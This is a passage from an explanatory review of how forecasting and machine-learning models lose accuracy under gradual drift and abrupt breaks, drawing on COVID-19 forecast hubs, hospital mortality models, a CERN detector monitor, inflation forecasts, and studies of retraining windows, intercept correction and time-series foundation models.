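| Publisher of a news article, F1 | 2009–10 to 2015–16 | 41.7 | 35.8 | Luu and colleagues |
| Conference of an AI paper, F1 | 2009–11 to 2018–20 | 7.0 | 13.0 | Luu and colleagues |
| News summaries, Rouge-L | 2009–10 to 2015–16 | 7.4 | 2.8 | Luu and colleagues |
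| Restaurant ratings, F1 | 2013 to 2019 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Luu and colleagues |
| Newspaper section, F1 | 1987–2004 | 6.0 | 8.4 | Agarwal and Nenkova |
| Sentiment of product reviews, F1 | 2001–18 | Rose by 4.0 | 5.0 | Agarwal and Nenkova |
| Sex from school portraits, accuracy | 1930–2013 | 18.5 | 13 to 15 | Yao and colleagues |
| Death in hospital, AUC | 2008–19 | 18.0 | 18.1 | Yao and colleagues |
| Return to hospital, accuracy | 2008–19 | 11.7 | None | Yao and colleagues |
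| Topic of a news headline, accuracy | 2012–18 | 9.0 | 7.7 | Yao and colleagues |
| Subject of a paper from its title, accuracy | 2007–22 | 7.8 | 6.2 | Yao and colleagues |
| Land use from satellite images, accuracy | 2002–17 | 4.0 | 3.7 | Yao and colleagues |
| Subject of a paper from its abstract, AUC | 2000–25 | About 3 | Not reported | Holzinger and Colletti |
| News summaries, perplexity | 2012–16 | Not reported | About 30% higher | Madaan and colleagues |

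The range for portraits arises because Yao and colleagues give two different scores for the older model.

Dividing an older model's shortfall in performance by its extra years of age gives a rough background rate of decay. Luu and colleagues and Agarwal and Nenkova studied twelve language tasks between them. The rate was between 0 and 1.4 points a year for ten of the tasks and about 6 points a year for the other two, identifying a politician's party and identifying an article's publisher.

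The figures are hard to compare across tasks. A loss of 10 points means more when guessing scores 50 than when it scores close to zero, and a point of F1 is not the same as a point of accuracy. Luu and colleagues trained each model on a single period, whereas Yao and colleagues combined all the earlier years.

The choice of training and test dates can affect measured accuracy as much as the task does. On the yearbook portraits, Yao and colleagues trained on the years before 1970, tested up to four decades ahead, and found an average accuracy of 79.5%. Madaan and colleagues updated a similar network year by year, tested each version on the following ten years, and found an average of 92.6%.

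## What happened to models at abrupt breaks

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-documented break that many forecasters faced at once. Researchers in several countries ran forecast hubs, shared archives to which independent teams submitted weekly predictions in a common format before anyone knew the outcome. Many teams did not use machine learning. Some simulated how infection spreads, others extrapolated recent trends, and one team in Germany and Poland pooled people's judgements. Their record still matters for machine learning because an error that appears across all these methods cannot come from a shared algorithm.

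### Scoring a forecast that gives a range

Hub forecasts include ranges as well as a single figure. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Low coverage means the forecaster was too confident. But anyone can get high coverage by giving very wide intervals, so the hubs also use a score that penalises width.

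Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, set out this score. Take an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The weighted interval score combines N such intervals with the error of the median forecast:

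weighted interval score = (|outcome − median| + sum over intervals of α × interval score) / (2N + 1)

Lower is better, and the units are those of the outcome, such as cases per week.

Suppose three forecasters predict next week's cases, each giving 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. The first gives 930–1,070, 870–1,130 and 800–1,200. The second shifts the first forecaster's median and intervals up by 50. The third keeps the first forecaster's median but makes each interval twice as wide.

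| Forecast | Median | 95% interval | Score if cases are 1,000 | Score if cases are 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, no change | 1,000 | 800–1,200 | 20 | 406 |
| Narrow, slight rise | 1,050 | 850–1,250 | 27 | 356 |
| Wide, no change | 1,000 | 600–1,400 | 41 | 312 |

When cases jump to 1,500, the second forecaster gets the direction right but still scores worse than the third, who predicted no change and expressed more uncertainty.

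### Case forecasts in the United States

The largest record comes from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Between July 2020 and December 2021, the teams predicted weekly cases one to four weeks ahead for the country, its states and its counties. Coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

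The hub also published an ensemble, the median of the submitted forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the states' outcomes, even for forecasts one week ahead. In December 2021, as Omicron spread, its score was the worst of the whole period, and most places' case counts fell outside its intervals at every horizon. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts that month.

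Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into rises, peaks, falls and low points to see when forecasts failed. Teams generally predicted too few cases during rises and too many during falls. Most teams kept predicting the old trend after it had ended. Predictions of an increase were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, and teams often predicted further decline for weeks when cases had already levelled off.

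The teams erred in the same direction, but the size of their shared error is unknown because Lopez and colleagues did not calculate correlations between the teams' errors. The 9.7 million forecasts also amount to far fewer than 9.7 million separate tests, because they cover only a handful of national waves, and each wave hit many states and counties at about the same time.

The hub's naive baseline repeats the latest week's count, with a range based on past weekly changes. Only seven of 22 models beat it on state forecasts, and 11 beat it on national ones. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's summary that most forecasts beat the baseline. When counts were rising or falling, the baseline outscored most teams even though it never predicts a change. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider ranges, as in the example above.

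The ensemble and one team's entry both beat the baseline on average in all four phases. The entry combined three machine-learning models, which the team reweighted by hand each week. It had the best scores by most measures, and its 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the entry was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

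Ensembles did well against their members in Europe too. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023), the ensemble for 32 countries outscored 83% of participating models on cases and 91% on deaths. Comparisons like these cannot reveal a shared failure, because an error common to every model does not change their order. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), an ensemble of three kinds of model consistently beat its members but was least accurate when conditions changed quickly, such as around peaks.

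### Deaths were easier to forecast

Forecasts of deaths held up better. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's score was 39% better than the baseline's, and its 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes. The two best single models' scores were 37% and 36% better than the baseline's.

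The likely reason is that deaths follow cases. A rise in reported cases gives forecasters some warning of a rise in deaths, and 24 of the 28 models used case counts. Nothing in the usual public health data gives a similar warning of a rise in cases.

The models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. During some waves, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

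The ensemble's rank also suggests that the models missed together. It placed in the top half of all models on more than three-quarters of its forecasts. But in its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, around the start of December 2020, 15 of 26 other models beat it. If every forecast is too low, about half of them are closer to the truth than their median. A widely shared miss would therefore give the ensemble a middling rank, although the score also depends on the width of the intervals.

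### Mechanistic and statistical models at turning points

Mechanistic models represent how infection spreads. Compartmental models track how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, and agent-based models simulate individuals. Statistical models mostly extrapolate patterns in the data. Lopez and colleagues could not compare the two approaches because teams described their methods too briefly. The most accurate death forecasts came from both mechanistic and statistical models.

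Bracher and colleagues followed 15 models in the German and Polish hub from January to April 2021. Cases in Germany fell until late February, when the Alpha variant made them rise. On 15 February only one model predicted a rise, and it predicted a slower one than occurred. That model extrapolated recent growth county by county, so it may have picked up early rises in a few states, but earlier in the decline it had also predicted turning points that never came. The models that missed the rise included compartmental models, models that extrapolated growth rates and models that relied on human judgement.

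Such different methods can miss together because over a few weeks they make nearly the same assumption. A compartmental model whose transmission rate stays constant predicts roughly constant growth, just as a fitted trend does. If weekly cases have been changing by a factor g and the factor becomes g*, then

forecast / outcome = (g / g*)ʰ

at h weeks ahead. If g was 0.9 and becomes 1.2, the forecast is 25% too low after one week and 68% too low after four. Only three of the 26 US case models assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

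Information about the change mattered more than the type of model. On 1 March, two compartmental models for Germany began to account for the new variant. One went from the most optimistic forecast to the most pessimistic, and the other was among the first to predict a rise.

At the Polish peak in early April, two agent-based models built by Polish teams predicted the downturn quite well, while most other models, and the ensemble, predicted that cases would keep rising. The ensemble took the median, so two outlying forecasts could hardly move it. The two teams said afterwards that they had expected the tighter restrictions of 27 March and a possible seasonal effect. Over the whole study, one of their models had an average score of 11,380 for cases two weeks ahead, compared with 16,241 for the ensemble and 22,709 for a naive baseline.

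This was a single peak, and no agent-based model covered Germany, so the success could reflect local knowledge rather than the method. The ensemble's longer-range forecasts were poor in both countries. When Bracher and colleagues added their earlier study period, from autumn 2020, the ensemble failed to beat the naive baseline on cases three and four weeks ahead. Its four-week 95% intervals contained the outcome 13 of 19 times in Germany and 10 of 19 times in Poland.

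### Predicting deaths after surgery

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) compared machine-learning methods trained on the same hospital records. They used 102,666 surgical cases from a Munich hospital, dated June 2014 to December 2019, to build 269 models that predict which patients will die in hospital after an operation. They tested every model on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and on 2,251 from April and May, during the first wave of COVID-19.

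The table gives two average scores for each type of model. AUC is again the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. The precision–recall score is roughly the share of flagged patients who died, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Ranking patients at random would give a precision–recall score of about 0.01, the death rate.

| Type | Models | AUC before | AUC in first wave | Precision–recall before | Precision–recall in first wave |
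|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised regression | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting | 32 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| XGBoost | 198 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Neural network | 22 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Combinations of the above | 14 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All | 269 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

AUC fell by similar amounts for every model type within a few months. The drops for the two random forests were not statistically significant, and the single regression model could not be tested for significance. The best models of the six types shared only eight of their 100 most important inputs, so dependence on one shared input is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

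Yet the evidence that the pandemic caused the fall is weaker than it appears from the table. Only 22 patients in the first-wave group died, so each death accounts for 1/22 of the AUC, or 0.045. If one of these patients dropped from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom, that alone would lower the AUC by nearly as much as the average fall of 0.05. The significance tests treat the models as separate observations, but all the models were tested on the same 22 deaths, so a few unusual patients could have lowered every score together.

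The patients from early 2020 also seem to have been easy to classify. The average precision–recall score was 0.22 for them but only 0.12 for the fifth of the 2014–19 cases that Kagerbauer and colleagues set aside for validation. Measured from the validation score, the score fell by 0.05, to 0.07, instead of by 0.15.

A real decline is plausible because hospitals postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were older and sicker on average. Doctors ordered blood for 37.7% of them, up from 27.0% of patients before. With fewer healthy patients to rank below the seriously ill ones, a model would score lower even if the relation between a patient's condition and risk of death stayed the same. Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried giving older data less weight, training only on the latest six months, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the fall.

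*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same hospital, used XGBoost and a neural network. XGBoost's AUC was 0.951 before the pandemic and 0.914 in the first wave (95% confidence interval 0.871 to 0.957). The neural network's was 0.942 before the pandemic and also 0.914 in the first wave (0.855 to 0.975). Both intervals include the pre-pandemic AUC, so the results are compatible with no fall. The study also does not provide independent confirmation, because its first-wave group, like the later study's, consisted of 2,251 patients from April and May 2020, 22 of whom died.

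After the first wave, the two models' AUCs no longer moved together. XGBoost's AUC rose to 0.931 and then to 0.944, where it stayed for another period. The neural network's went to 0.907, then 0.958, then 0.899.

### Nine years of intensive care without a pandemic

Slow change can harm a model's performance more than a sudden break. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital for 2008–10 and tested them on patients up to 2019. For predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, AUC had fallen by 0.090 by 2017–19 (interval 0.080 to 0.101). That is larger than the average fall in Munich, though it took about nine years. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than it did in 2008–10.

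Long stays in intensive care also became noticeably harder for the old model to predict, but the change was smaller for deaths and the need for a ventilator. On those two tasks, newer training data did not always help.

As on the Wild-Time datasets, methods designed to find lasting relations brought no real gain. Some did slightly better than ordinary training on the 2008–16 records, and others did slightly worse. The study tested only one type of neural network, so it cannot show whether other types would have declined in parallel.

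### A detector monitor that stopped raising alarms

*Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring* (Julson, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-learning system that went through both slow and large shifts. The system monitors part of the CMS particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. A small neural network learns to reconstruct maps of how many particle hits each detector cell records. A cell may be faulty if its reconstruction is badly wrong.

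The researchers trained the monitor on one data-taking run from 2018 and inserted artificial faults into other maps. The monitor detected every dead cell in the run it was trained on. It gradually missed more over the following 2018 runs, all within about three weeks, and missed large numbers in data from 2022. It detected 54.9% of dead cells across all the runs. Detection of cells recording 80% of their normal hits fell from 96.7% to 24.7%.

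Part of the detector lost power in 2018, leaving a hole in that year's maps. The average number of hits also fell by about 60% between the last 2018 run and the first 2022 run. There are no data from the years between, so the drop could have happened at any time in that gap.

The way the alarm works explains why the monitor failed quietly. For each cell it adds up the reconstruction errors over T = 5 successive maps and calculates

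z = |sum of errors − Tμ| / (√T × σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that cell's error on the original data. It raises an alarm only if the largest z exceeds the second largest by more than 30% of the largest. Suppose a dead cell has a z of 10 and the next cell has 2. The gap is 80%, and the alarm goes off. Now suppose a change in conditions moves a healthy cell's average error by 4σ. Its z becomes 5 × 4/√5, or 8.9, the gap shrinks to 11%, and the monitor reports nothing.

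This is a location shift in the errors. When Julson and colleagues recalculated μ and σ from fault-free new data, without retraining the network, detection rose to 99.7% for dead cells and 86.3% for cells at 80% of normal. Most of the loss in performance therefore came from out-of-date reference values, and the network still distinguished faulty cells from healthy ones.

### Inflation forecasts after 2020

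Professional forecasters and policymakers both failed to predict the surge in prices after the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares their forecasts with those of households. These forecasters are people, some of whom use statistical models, so their errors provide little evidence about any particular algorithm. But they do show that separate groups can go wrong at the same time when they rely on similar information and similar ideas about how the economy works.

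The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, of forecasts about one year ahead. The first three groups forecast core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and the others forecast overall consumer prices.

| Group | Before the pandemic | Forecasts made in 2020–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policymakers | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Financial firms that trade with the Federal Reserve | 0.36 | 1.46 |
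| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| Investment-bank economists | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households, University of Michigan survey | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households, New York Fed survey | 1.83 | 2.55 |

In December 2020 the policymakers' median forecast for core inflation was 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022. Actual core inflation was 4.5% and 4.7%. A year later, with prices already rising fast, the forecasts for 2022 were 2.7% from policymakers, 2.5% from the financial firms and 2.3% from the professional forecasters. These three forecasts were within 0.4 points of one another, and all were at least 2 points too low. Averaging them would have reduced the mean squared error by about half a percent.

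In calm years, households had forecast inflation much less accurately than professionals, mainly because they expected too much of it. When the pandemic began, households raised their forecasts while professionals lowered theirs. The households' old bias did not fully account for their better forecasts when prices surged. After the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error, the Michigan households still had a smaller error than the investment-bank economists, at 2.48 points compared with 3.01.

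The households' different approach only partly protected them. Those in the Michigan survey also expected inflation to come down sooner than it did, though not as soon as the professionals expected. From 2023 the professionals were again more accurate.

In *Cross-Country Inflation Expectations*, Smith (2025) measured how closely forecast errors move together across 46 countries. From 2001 to 2020, a single common factor explained on average 3% of the variation in each country's errors, with averages of 6% in advanced economies and less than 1% in emerging ones. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, it explained 48%. The share was 62% in the G7 and Western Europe, 40% in Asia and the Pacific, and 37% in Latin America.

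Assuming the factor moves all the countries' errors in the same direction and nothing else links them, the average correlation between countries' errors was 0.03 over the whole period and 0.48 in the crisis. But a worldwide surprise, such as a jump in oil prices, could produce this difference even if forecasters in different countries had nothing else in common.

The 48% may also overstate the contrast. If errors varied at least as much in the crisis as in other years, three years at 48% would alone bring the twenty-year figure to about 7%, more than double the 3% Smith reports. Smith may therefore have estimated the factor separately for the crisis, and a factor fitted to three years can pick up chance movements that would cancel out over twenty. The data end in 2020, so they miss the later surge in inflation, which would have been the natural test.

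## How long models take to recover

A model recovers from a break once its users notice the change, gather data from the new regime and refit the model. Each step takes time, and a delay in one delays the next. Some methods shorten the process by correcting forecasts automatically, and pretrained forecasting models are used without refitting.

### Noticing the change

The simplest break test, the Chow test, fits a model separately to the data before and after a suspected date and checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would produce. When the date is unknown, the Quandt–Andrews test makes this comparison at every plausible date and takes the largest difference. Some date will always look unusual by chance, so the threshold for declaring a break must be higher than in a test of one date.

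A rough calculation shows why tests are slow. Suppose a long-stable mean shifts by D, and single observations vary around it with a standard deviation of s. After k new observations, their average has a standard error of about s/√k. If the test needs a gap of c standard errors, it will typically detect the shift when

k ≈ (cs/D)²

With c = 3 and s = 1, a shift of 2 takes about three observations to detect, and a shift of 0.2 takes 225. Smaller shifts also add less error to each forecast. Over the k observations it takes to detect a shift of size D, the added squared error totals about k × D², or c²s², which is the same for large and small shifts.

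Lee (2026), in *Predicting Factor Decay*, describes a change that took six years to detect. In daily American stock returns from 1990 to 2024, the return on cheap stocks relative to expensive ones once helped to predict the next day's return on small companies relative to large ones. The Quandt–Andrews test dates the break in this relation to June 1998. Lee then ran a version of the test using only the data available at the end of each year from 2000 to 2020. It first detected the break with data up to 2004, and detected it again in every later year.

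The relation was weak, explaining about 2% of the variation on calm days before 2008. If it had vanished suddenly, the calculation above suggests a delay of about 430 trading days, or less than two years. But it seems to have faded, with some predictive power left until 2007, and a gradual change is harder to detect. The date is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1993 to 2014. Lee chose this pair of returns after screening 30, so the relation may have been partly a coincidence. It did not hold in data from 2013 to 2024, which is consistent with either a coincidence or a real decline.

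Faster detectors raise more false alarms. Lee compared three ways of classifying each day's market as calm, elevated or in crisis. On average, a model updated daily detected a change after 0.2 days, one refitted monthly after 6.6 days, and a simple volatility threshold after 18.3 days. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false alarms, were 0.22, 0.39 and 0.48 respectively. None was more than 53% accurate, and calm days made up 53.6% of the whole record, so labelling every day calm might have done as well.

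### When outcomes arrive late

Testing a model's errors requires outcomes, which may take months to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer disputes the payment, a subscription service knows that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender sees a default months after making the loan. This delay adds to the time the test itself takes, and it also holds up refitting, which needs outcomes too.

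Teams therefore watch the inputs, which they have immediately. But as Leest and colleagues point out, input drift is only weakly correlated with lost performance. A whole group of columns can go missing with little effect if the model hardly uses them, while a short delay in updating one important column can seriously reduce performance.

The same drift can also have different causes. Suppose a music service's records show that users have become less active. They may really be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or an error in combining two database tables may have put zeros in the records of people who listen as much as ever. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases for a model that predicts cancellations, then tried to estimate its F1 score without knowing the outcomes for the new records. One method gave more weight to old records that resembled the new ones. Another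 matched each new record with an old one and used the old record's outcome. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true score.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting old records | Matching records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the cause it assumed. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the three.

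Retraining a model only when drift is detected saves work, but it can fail when changes are short and sudden. Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, compared this approach with monthly retraining at the Dutch bank ING, using 16 forecasts of processor and memory use on eight machines. Waiting for a drift alarm cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Error was lower on seven forecasts, the same on one and higher on eight. Most differences were small, but for memory use on one machine the error was 19% higher.

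That machine's load changed abruptly and often. After each alarm, the detector was inactive while it collected data for a new reference period, so it probably missed the changes during that time. The retraining after the first alarm also seems to have come too early, when the model had little post-change data to learn from.

### What a training window costs

Once a team knows that conditions have changed, it has to decide how much old data to keep. Consider a forecaster who uses the average of the last w observations, called the window. The mean shifted by D, and k observations have arrived since. While k is below w, the window contains k new observations and w − k old ones, so its average misses the new mean by D(1 − k/w). Noise with variance s² adds s²/w, giving

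squared error in the estimated mean = D²(1 − k/w)² + s²/w

Once k reaches w, only s²/w is left. The table compares two windows for D = 2 and s = 1.

| Observations since the shift | w = 20 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 3.62 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 3.25 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.57 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 or more | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The short window recovers after 20 observations. The long window takes 100 to recover fully and is less accurate than the short one until the ninetieth observation.

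Which window is better overall depends on how often the mean shifts. Over a whole recovery, old observations add a total of about 135 to the long window's squared error and 29 to the short window's. When the mean is stable, the long window's squared error is 0.04 lower per forecast. The long window is therefore better only if shifts of this size are more than about 2,700 observations apart, which is over ten years of daily stock prices. For shifts of 0.5, the threshold is about 170 observations.

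Teams with the same window also share most of their error during the recovery. Suppose ten teams use w = 20 on separate samples from the same process. Ten observations after the shift, each team's squared error is 1.05, of which 1.00 is shared. Averaging the ten estimates reduces it to 1.005, only 4% less. Twenty observations after the shift, the shared error is gone, and averaging removes 90% of the rest. If all the teams use the same series, their estimates are identical and averaging never helps.

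Teams that use different windows recover at different times, but until they recover, their estimates all err in the same direction. At k = 10, averaging the estimates from w = 20 and w = 100 gives a squared error of about 1.98, almost twice that of the w = 20 estimate alone.

*SynForecast* (2026) shows in a controlled experiment that recovery depends on how a method uses its history. The experiment used generated monthly series of 144 observations, with a single jump of three typical standard deviations added at a chosen point. A method that repeats last year's values was unaffected unless the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that used the latest 18 observations was strongly affected by jumps within that span and hardly at all by earlier ones.

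The third method, exponential smoothing, was fitted to the whole history, yet it handled a jump six observations back far better than the others. Exponential smoothing can give recent values much more weight, so a method fitted to a long record isn't necessarily slow to adapt.

### Complex models need longer windows

Even a team that knows when a break happened may reduce its error by keeping some data from before it. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, credit this point to Pesaran and Timmermann, who showed in 2007 that the best window balances the bias from old data against the noise from having few new observations. In the example of the mean, if D = 0.5 and five new observations have arrived, using only those five gives a squared error of 0.20. Adding the last three observations from before the break reduces it to 0.16.

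Capponi and colleagues extend the argument to the choice of model. They prove that, up to constant factors, a model's squared error beyond unavoidable noise is at most the sum of three terms:

- misfit, or how far the best model of the chosen type is from the current relation;
- estimation error, which rises with the model's complexity and falls as the window gets longer;
- staleness, the largest difference between the current distribution and that of any period in the window.

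A more complex model reduces misfit but needs a longer window of data to control its estimation error, and a longer window is more likely to include an outdated regime. The proof treats different periods as independent. In the worst case, no method can avoid error from outdated data.

In one of their examples, the slope of a relation drifts by η each period, and the relation also has a slight curve of height γ. Leaving out constants, the best window is η^(−1/2) observations for a straight line and η^(−3/5) for a flexible curve, or 100 and about 250 when η = 0.0001. The error bounds are then γ² + 0.01 for the line and 0.025 for the flexible curve, so the line has the lower bound unless γ is above about 0.12. Faster drift raises that threshold.

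Capponi and colleagues then predicted returns for 17 American industries from 1990 to 2016. In each of the three recessions, a linear model fitted to the latest 64 months beat a random forest fitted to the full history in more than half of the industries. The two differed in both model type and window length, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. In some other years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, a random forest fitted to the short window beat one fitted to the full history in at least half of the industries.

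They also built a procedure that chooses the model and the window from the data. It compares two models by their recent errors and includes older results only as long as they agree with the newer ones, allowing for noise. Over the whole period, it explained 4.9% of the variation in returns, 14% more than the best fixed-window method.

The procedure's advantage varied between recessions. In the 1990 recession it explained 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window, and the medium and long windows did worse than forecasting zero. But the best long-window method came close in 2001, explaining 11.7% against the procedure's 12.5%, and in 2008, at 3.9% against 4.1%. Switching to short windows in every recession would therefore have been a mistake. The procedure's main benefit is that investors don't need to know in advance which window will work. It still depends on recent outcomes,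 so it would adapt more slowly where those arrive late.

### Corrections that adapt faster

Forecasters can remove much of the error from a location shift without re-estimating the model. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) discusses intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the earlier series with r = 0.5, whose mean moves from 2 to 6, the old model's forecasts are 2 too low in every period after the shift. After the first miss, a forecaster using intercept correction adds 2 to the model's next forecast of 3 and gets 5, which matches the outcome, so the bias is gone after one observation.

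Differencing, which forecasts from recent changes instead of the distance to a long-run mean, gives the same result. In this series the corrected forecast works out as

y(t−1) + r(y(t−1) − y(t−2))

or the latest value plus half the latest change. The old mean has dropped out, so it no longer matters that it is wrong.

The correction adds noise because the latest error includes that period's random disturbance, which carries over into the next forecast. If the noise has variance s², the expected squared error with the correction is 2s², whether or not there has been a shift. Without the correction, it is s² before a shift and s² + (1 − r)²D² after a shift of D. With s = 1, the correction raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2 before the shift and lowers it from 5 to 2 afterwards. Averaging the last few errors adds less noise but takes longer to remove the bias, just as a longer window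 does.

Forecasters who apply intercept correction to the same series still make correlated errors, because each correction adds the same past disturbance to the forecast. The correction replaces a large shared bias with smaller shared noise, which averaging the forecasts cannot remove.

Castle and colleagues show both sides of the trade-off with British data. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for forecasts one period ahead. A vector autoregression predicts several series from their recent values, and an equilibrium-correction model adjusts its forecasts towards a long-run relation.

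| Forecast | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected or differenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2008–11 | Autoregression | 1.65 | 0.98 |
| Annual growth, 2008–11 | Vector autoregression | 2.04 | 1.14 |
| Unemployment, 2009–14 | Vector autoregression | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Unemployment, 2009–14 | Equilibrium correction | 1.08 | 1.37 |

Growth collapsed in 2008, and correction cut the errors in growth forecasts by over 40%. The relation used to forecast unemployment did not shift, so correction only added noise. The samples are small, with at most 14 quarters for growth and six years for unemployment, and the growth figures include revisions that were not available at the time. In practice, an error in the latest figure looks exactly like a break, but a forecaster should adjust to a break and ignore a measurement error.

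### Time to recovery and models that never refit

Time-series foundation models are meant to work without refitting. As *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes, developers pretrain a network on many different series. Users then give it the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without fitting any parameters to that series, which is called zero-shot forecasting. When conditions change, the model can adapt only through the history it receives as input.

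Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should judge such models by how fast they adapt, not by their accuracy in stable periods. If a break occurs at time t, they define

time to recovery = the smallest k ≥ 1 for which error(t + k) ≤ average error before the break

This definition captures what users want to know, but it is flawed because it compares the error of a single forecast with an average, so one lucky forecast counts as recovery. For the forecaster with w = 100, D = 2 and s = 1, using absolute error, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the first six forecasts will meet the definition, when 94% of the bias remains. It would be safer to require the average error over several forecasts to return to its old level.

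If the new regime is harder to predict, even a perfect model may never regain its old accuracy. A model's accuracy can also recover without the model adapting. On one of ING's machines, the error of a model that was never retrained rose sharply and then fell, apparently because the load had returned to its earlier pattern.

Dai and colleagues doubt that one pretrained model can serve every kind of time series. A spike means something different in a share price, a heartbeat and a turbine's vibration, so they think a model trained on all of these will learn little more than how to smooth. They also argue that recent values may not show which process produced them. Their example is the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which could come from a random walk drifting upwards or a controlled system approaching a target of 10. A model that cannot distinguish the two processes will average two incompatible forecasts.

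The example does not quite work, because the system it describes closes a fixed share of the remaining gap at each step. Starting from 1 and 2, the system would continue with 2.89, 3.68 and 4.38. Noise could hide the difference over five observations, but pretrained models often receive hundreds. The general point still holds just after a break, when only a few observations come from the new regime.

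Their other main argument, that a model cannot predict an outside intervention from past values, applies equally to a small model refitted every day. This argument supports giving models information about the intervention, as with the British furlough scheme and as Dai and colleagues recommend, more than it supports avoiding pretraining.

The pretrained models do better on standard tests. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* reports a comparison across 97 tasks in which three of them each had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural alternative listed. Dai and colleagues reply that some test data had leaked into the pretraining data. Leakage would be especially misleading for breaks, because a model pretrained on data from after a break is not being tested on an unforeseen one.

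Some evidence suggests that models recover slowly. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that zero-shot forecasts overshot just after a shock subsided, and that errors then returned only gradually to their earlier level. Forecasts made after the pandemic remained systematically biased. The study recommends modest fine-tuning (further training on the new data) or correcting the bias, which is close to intercept correction.

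Fine-tuning can make forecasts worse when new data are scarce, as they are after a break. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), fine-tuning the best zero-shot model raised its error by 10–52% on six short datasets. The study suggests that pretrained models do well on such datasets because classical methods have too few observations to fit. If so, zero-shot forecasts may be most useful early in a new regime, and refitted models later.

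Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested models on two years of daily electricity use in a single home, which no model had seen in pretraining. A small network trained from scratch had an average error of 4.28, compared with 4.49 for a fine-tuned version of TimesFM, a pretrained model about 10,000 times larger. They conclude that small specialised models can do better. But another pretrained model they tested, TiReX, had an error of 3.78 without being fitted to the home's data, using the same length of history and forecast. If the test days were also the same, TiReX was more accurate than both.

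### Large shifts that do little damage

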